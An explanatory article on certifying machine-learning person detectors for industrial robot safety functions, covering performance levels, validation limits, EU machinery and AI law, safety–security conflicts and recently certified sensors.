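Every row depends on a sensor detecting a person and locating them correctly, so each response is a safety function with a required performance level (PL). Under ISO 13849, engineers derive that level from two-way choices about severity, exposure and avoidance, which Electronic Specifier lists. An operator who reaches into the hand-over area all day has frequent exposure, and a hand crushed by the arm is a serious injury. If the operator can usually pull away in time, the standard's decision tree leads to PL d, and otherwise to PL e. A slight injury, rare exposure and an easy escape would lead to PL a.

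The engineers then design the safety functions and validate them against the written requirements. They might place a test object in the sensor's field, unplug a cable while the arm is moving, and measure how far the arm travels before it stops. If the factory later fits a different gripper or moves the table, they have to check which parts of the assessment still hold.

### A specification nobody can read

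The requirement "Stop the arm when a person comes within 1.05 m" is easy to understand. Engineers can turn it into a physical test for a distance sensor by stating the smallest object the sensor must detect and at what range. The IEC 61496 standards for protective sensors use test pieces for this purpose.

Engineers cannot make a test piece that represents everything a trained network would classify as a person, because the classification depends on weights learned from the training images. If the detector finds a dummy in blue overalls, the engineers know only that it finds that dummy under those conditions. It is worth testing every combination of a longer list of conditions, such as crouching, winter jackets, welding masks and poor light, but the list will include only conditions that somebody thought of.

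Long trials can reveal some of the others. If a system runs for T hours without a dangerous failure, its true failure rate is below about 3/T with 95% confidence, provided the trial conditions match those of later use. Demonstrating a rate below 10^-6 per hour therefore takes three million hours without a dangerous failure, which is 342 years for one cell or 125 days for 1,000 cells running around the clock. A large manufacturer could run such a trial with the cameras only recording while scanners protect the workers, but 1,000 similar cells would show the network less variety than one might expect from three million hours.

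Retraining weakens this evidence. If an engineer adds photographs of crouching workers to the training data, retraining can change weights throughout the network, and the new version may miss someone in a yellow jacket whom the old version found. Engineers can compare two versions of an ordinary program line by line and concentrate on the parts that changed, but comparing two files of weights shows millions of slightly different numbers, which doesn't tell engineers what to test again.

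A manufacturer that has stored its trial images can test the new version on them, which is much cheaper than repeating the trial. This works well once or twice. But if the developers keep using failures on those images to improve the network, the images gradually become training data, and a good result on them no longer shows how the network will perform on new workers. The manufacturer then needs new recordings.

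### European law in December 2026

On 20 January 2027, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, replaces the Machinery Directive, 2006/42/EC, for new machines sold in the European Union. IBF Solutions notes that a correction moved the date from 14 January. The regulation applies directly in every member state and covers software as well as hardware.

The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, a summary of the law, lists six categories of product that an independent body must assess before sale. Two of them are safety components "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" and machines with such systems built in. The law therefore allows machine learning in a safety function, but the manufacturer cannot be the only one to assess it.

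These lists can change. According to the European Commission's *MEG meeting minutes* (2025), member states had to submit accident data by 20 July 2025 and must do so every five years, after which the Commission has a year to propose changes. This is slow for a technology in which a detector from 2018 is already considered old.

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, would have imposed a second set of requirements on the same products. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and removed machinery from the products to which the Act's technical requirements apply directly. The Commission must instead add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, by KAN, the German body that represents occupational safety in standards work, reports that this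 change came at short notice and remained contentious for a long time.

A manufacturer should now need only one conformity assessment for a vision system that detects people, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026). EUROGIP adds that the effect on safety will depend on the new requirements the Commission writes. These must reflect the AI Act's rules on risk management, data, documentation, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, monitoring products after sale and reporting serious incidents.

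For up to 18 months, then, the Machinery Regulation applies without the detailed AI requirements. In the meantime, manufacturers may use harmonised standards written for the AI Act, and the general safety requirements apply in full. Where there are no harmonised standards, the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises companies to base their risk assessment on current technical standards and to consider the state of science to avoid liability. Researchers have published attacks with printed patches for years, so a manufacturer would have trouble arguing that such an attack was unforeseeable.

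The Digital Omnibus also changed the AI Act's definition of a safety component. A component now counts if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure endangers them. A camera that detects people clearly qualifies, but the card picker's detector is harder to classify. Its purpose was automation, which is not a safety function in itself according to the law's introductory text, but its failure brought a gripper down on someone's hand. The second criterion seems to cover it, so a manufacturer shouldn't assume that a guidance network is exempt.

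### Is a frozen network "self-evolving"?

Most detectors stop learning before the customer receives them because the manufacturer freezes their weights. After that, the same image always produces the same output. How closely anyone outside the company will examine such a detector depends on whether it has "self-evolving behaviour".

The Machinery Regulation gives no explicit technical definition of "self-evolving behaviour" (Intertek, 2025). Intertek, a testing and certification company, reads the term broadly. It argues that a trained network's complex behaviour is a form of evolution that took place during training and appears during operation. Intertek therefore concludes that the stricter rules probably cover even frozen, pre-trained networks.

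Intertek's reading seems strained. IBF Solutions quotes the Regulation's general principles, which require the risk assessment to include foreseeable hazards that arise during a machine's life from the "intended evolution" of its behaviour. That phrase fits a system that changes after sale much better than one that was fixed before sale. Intertek also sells the assessments that its reading would make compulsory. But the reasons for wanting an outside assessment, such as the missing specification, apply equally to a frozen network.

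The answer may make little practical difference for a camera sold separately as a protective device. The Regulation puts devices that detect people on a second list. Manufacturers of devices on that list may assess their own products only if they follow harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. EUROGIP says no harmonised standards for AI exist yet under the Regulation, so the camera's manufacturer would probably need an independent body to assess it anyway.

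The dispute matters more when a company builds a frozen network into a complete robot cell. On the narrow reading, neither list would cover that cell, and the company could assess it itself, without an independent assessment. The AI Act's definition of a high-risk product also depends on whether product law requires an independent assessment, so the AI requirements of 2028 might not apply to the cell either. The Commission could settle the question in its guide to the Regulation, but in November 2025 it was still setting up the group to draft the guide.

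Changes after sale raise a similar problem. The Regulation can treat a factory as the manufacturer if it modifies a machine in a way the manufacturer didn't plan, and the change creates a new hazard or increases a risk and makes new protective measures necessary. A factory that retrains a protective detector on its own photographs could take on that role without realising it. It is safer for the manufacturer to plan updates, test each version and control which one the machine can load.

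### Which rules cover explanations and attacks?

| Text | When it applies | Explanations | Resistance to attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218:2025 | Voluntary, and a harmonised standard since 7 September 2026 | No specific rule for trained networks | Cybersecurity, as far as it affects robot safety |
| Machinery Regulation | From 20 January 2027 | Autonomous, self-evolving machines must, where relevant, tell operators what they are going to do and why | Control systems must withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts that would create a hazard |
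| AI requirements to be added to it | By 2 August 2028 | Must reflect the AI Act's rule that users can interpret the output | Must reflect the AI Act's rules on poisoned data and adversarial examples |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Reporting duties since 11 September 2026, most other duties from 11 December 2027 | None | Secure design, protection of data and programs, and security updates |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469:2024 | Guidance only | Discusses transparency and explainability | Discusses malicious inputs |

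None of these texts requires a saliency map or an explanation of why a detector missed a particular worker. The AI Act's transparency rule aims to let the company using a system interpret its output and use it properly. A list of the postures, distances and lighting in which a detector fails would serve that purpose better than saliency maps. The Machinery Regulation's rule concerns planned movements. A display could show where the arm is about to go, but it could not show why if the VLA outputs only seven numbers.

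The Machinery Regulation also requires that autonomous or self-evolving machines be able to record data on the safety-related decisions of their software, and that the data be kept for a year. The data could include the camera images and model version that investigators need after an accident.

The AI Act is the most specific about attacks. It names adversarial examples, manipulated training data and tampering with pre-trained models, and requires measures against them where appropriate. It does not specify how large a patch or pixel change a system must withstand. An assessor would therefore have no legal threshold against which to judge, for example, a manufacturer's certified defence against patches covering 1% of the image.

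The Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, covers products with digital components and already requires manufacturers to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, with a first warning within 24 hours. A confirmed attack on a flaw like the one in PolyScope would trigger that duty. Robot makers are preparing for the Act's other requirements. *Universal Robots Embeds New Accessibility Features, Cybersecurity Platforms* (Mattalian, 2026) reports that Universal Robots is building security and compliance features into its newest robots and software. These features help against network intruders, but they don't prevent someone from misleading a robot's vision with a sticker on a box.

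There is less technical guidance on AI in safety functions. IBF Solutions describes ISO/TR 22100-5 (2021) as a first attempt to deal with machine learning in machinery, and says its contents also appear in the draft of the new ISO 12100, the general standard on risk assessment. ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) goes further and sorts systems by two questions.

TR 5469 classifies AI by what it does and how well existing methods can assess it. The AI may make decisions within a safety function, affect that function only indirectly, or have no influence on it because designers have kept them separate. Class I technology meets existing functional safety standards. For class II, engineers need additional methods and can identify suitable ones. For class III, they can't identify suitable methods. A small network whose outputs engineers can bound mathematically might reach class II, but a large detector used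 to find people in any posture is harder to place there. As a report, TR 5469 contains no binding requirements. A follow-up project, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to supply requirements, guidance and worked examples, but a technical specification doesn't by itself give a manufacturer the legal benefit of a harmonised standard.

### The United States

The US has no federal counterpart to the European rules on AI in machinery. OSHA, the workplace safety agency, has no standard for industrial robots and relies on general rules, including an employer's duty to keep the workplace free of recognised serious hazards. Companies mostly follow ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025, the American version of ISO 10218, and buy equipment that a testing laboratory has certified to a standard such as UL 1740, which covers robots and robotic equipment. An American manufacturer therefore answers mainly to its customers, its insurers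 and, after an accident, the courts.

### When safety and security conflict

European manufacturers will have to satisfy both safety and security assessors, who often mean different things by "risk". As Gleirscher and colleagues explain, safety engineers multiply the likelihood of a hazard by the severity of the injury. Security engineers consider the threat, the attacker's access and the value of what could be lost, which may be a trade secret. A printed patch is hard to fit into the safety formula because its likelihood depends on whether someone wants to use it. The security team may also rank it low if they are mainly protecting company data.

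The measures can also conflict. An access rule may block data that a safety function needs. Detailed logs help investigators reconstruct an accident, but writing them can slow or even lock up a time-critical program. A login that expires after a few minutes is good security at an office computer, but at a robot cell it must never prevent a worker from using the button that releases a clamped hand.

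Software updates cause the most trouble for learned vision. Gleirscher and colleagues note that security teams apply patches routinely, but that people rarely consider how the patches affect safety. The supplier may deliver an update only as a finished program, which the robot's manufacturer can't inspect. If someone publishes a pattern that hides workers from a particular detector, the security team will want a retrained version the same day, because anyone with a printer can copy the pattern. But the safety team will want weeks of tests, because the new version might miss workers whom the old one detected. Both concerns are valid, so the factory needs a previously designed and validated fallback, such as a scanner or a slower arm, to use in the meantime.

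One approach, in the technical report IEC TR 63069, is to draw a security perimeter around the system and analyse safety inside it. This suits attacks through the network, but an adversarial patch enters through the camera lens, which must admit light from outside the perimeter. Gleirscher and colleagues favour having the safety and security teams work separately but meet at fixed points to exchange information and settle trade-offs. Each retraining of a learned detector should be one of those points.

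They wrote in 2020 that they knew of no published research specifically on cobot security. The card-picker experiment and the attacks on VLAs have since changed that, but these studies of attacks didn't work out how the two kinds of assessor should reach a joint decision.

### Two systems certified in 2026

Two new protective systems were certified in 2026. The SR-1, from Sensory Robotics, combines 3D vision with other sensors to protect people around industrial arms without a fence. The ADAR One, from the Norwegian company Sonair, uses ultrasound and is meant mainly for mobile robots. An older camera from SICK is a useful comparison.

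| | SR-1 | ADAR One | safeVisionary2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 2026 | 2026 | 2023 |
| Sensing | 3D vision | Ultrasound | Time of flight of light |
| Performance level | PL d, category 3 | PL d | PL c |
| Dangerous failures per hour | 1.73 × 10^-7 | Below 1.5 × 10^-7 | |

The figures for the SR-1 come from *Sensory Robotics Launches UL-Certified 3D Virtual Robot Safety System* (Vision Systems Design), and those for the ADAR One come from *Sonair's ADAR One Becomes First 3D Sensor Certified for Human-Robot Safety* (New Equipment Digest). The safeVisionary2's performance level comes from *SICK launches 'first' 3D ToF camera with PL c* (Allinson, 2023).

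The SR-1's figure corresponds to one dangerous failure in about 660 years of continuous operation. Engineers normally calculate such a figure from the failure rates of the components, the number of channels and the share of faults that the system detects in itself. Thumm and colleagues' 9.5 × 10^-7 concerns wrong predictions and leaves out broken components, so a buyer can't conclude from the two numbers that the SR-1 is five or six times as safe.

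Neither product is clear evidence that an assessor has accepted a trained network in a safety function. The SR-1's developers say that it sees people, and Edwards, quoted in University of Cincinnati's *Fences down, human-robot collaboration up for Sensory Robotics* (2026), describes a design that would "continuously see people and adjust robot movements in real time". But the SR-1 stops the robot when "someone or something" gets too close, according to Supply & Demand Chain Executive's *Sensory Robotics Launches UL-Certified 3D Virtual Robot Safety System*, and a system that stops for anything does not need to recognise a person. The index terms for McLeod (2026), in *Machine Guarding*, include time-of-flight cameras, which measure distance directly, and a safety PLC, the conventional type of industrial safety controller.

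These details suggest that the SR-1 measures distance and doesn't classify objects, but they don't prove it. The certificate and the safety manual should state which function the assessors approved. The company's account of the approval, in Electronics For You's *3D vision system allows robots to work alongside humans*, mentions equipment failures, disruptions of the safety function and risks to workers. Tests for these would apply whether or not the SR-1 classifies objects, and the account doesn't mention missed detections or adversarial patches.

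The case that the ADAR One only measures distance is somewhat stronger. An ultrasonic sensor calculates the distance to an object from the time an echo takes to return, which requires no training. The certifier, exida, assessed it under IEC 61496, the standards that use test pieces. Machine Design's *Sonair Hits Robotics Milestone with First Certified 3D Ultrasonic Safety Sensor* does quote a description of the product as knowing reliably "that a human is nearby". An echo from a cart would presumably count as well, so this looks like marketing language for detecting an object. However, only the safety documents could rule out a learned processing step.

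If both systems only measure distance, a printed pattern has no obvious way to hide a worker from them, but they would also slow the robot for every cart. A certificate for the sensor doesn't cover the whole robot cell, so an integrator who puts an SR-1 next to an arm carrying sharp parts still has to assess the hazard from those parts.

### Should a trained network perform a safety function?

Some engineers would keep trained networks out of safety functions. The network could still guide the gripper, plan a path around people, or collect data from which an engineer redraws the protective zones, as in Bajrami and colleagues' two production cells. A scanner or another distance sensor would ultimately determine when the robot stops. The factory could then retrain the network every week without repeating the safety validation, and an adversarial patch could disrupt the work but couldn't disable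 the protection. The S2DeMa guidance similarly requires at least one other means of protection.

Supporters of allowing trained networks argue that simple sensors fail too, for example when an arm reaches over a scanner's flat beam. They can also point out that learned vision saved time in Bricher and Müller's screwing task, and that workers may be tempted to bypass a scanner that stops for every cart. European law already provides a route to approval through an independent assessment.

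The two sides disagree less than this suggests, mainly over whether a network may ever cancel a stop. Suppose the scanner alone meets PL d, and the network can stop the robot but can't overrule the scanner. The network then adds some protection, for example for the arm above the beam, and nobody has to prove how reliable it is. Few people who want to keep networks out of safety functions would object to that, but it saves no time because the robot still stops for every cart.

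Learned vision would need much more than a low failure rate on a public dataset before it could be trusted to protect workers. The manufacturer would need a fixed version of the model, a written list of the conditions it covers, and another device to detect when the cell leaves those conditions. It would also need recordings of many different workers at many sites, tests by attackers who know the design, and a second channel that fails for different reasons. Thumm and colleagues' system is a serious start, but it still lacks the recordings, the attacker tests and the second channel.

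Vision-language-action models (VLAs) are further from being ready to protect workers. *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control* (Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen, 2026) rated 324 general-purpose robot models against 149 criteria for industrial use. A language model made most of the judgments, and experts checked the method. Even the highest-rated models met only a fraction of the criteria. Such a model can work in a shared cell today if an independent safety function limits what the arm can do. The assessor then has to examine those limits and can treat the model's next movement as unknown.
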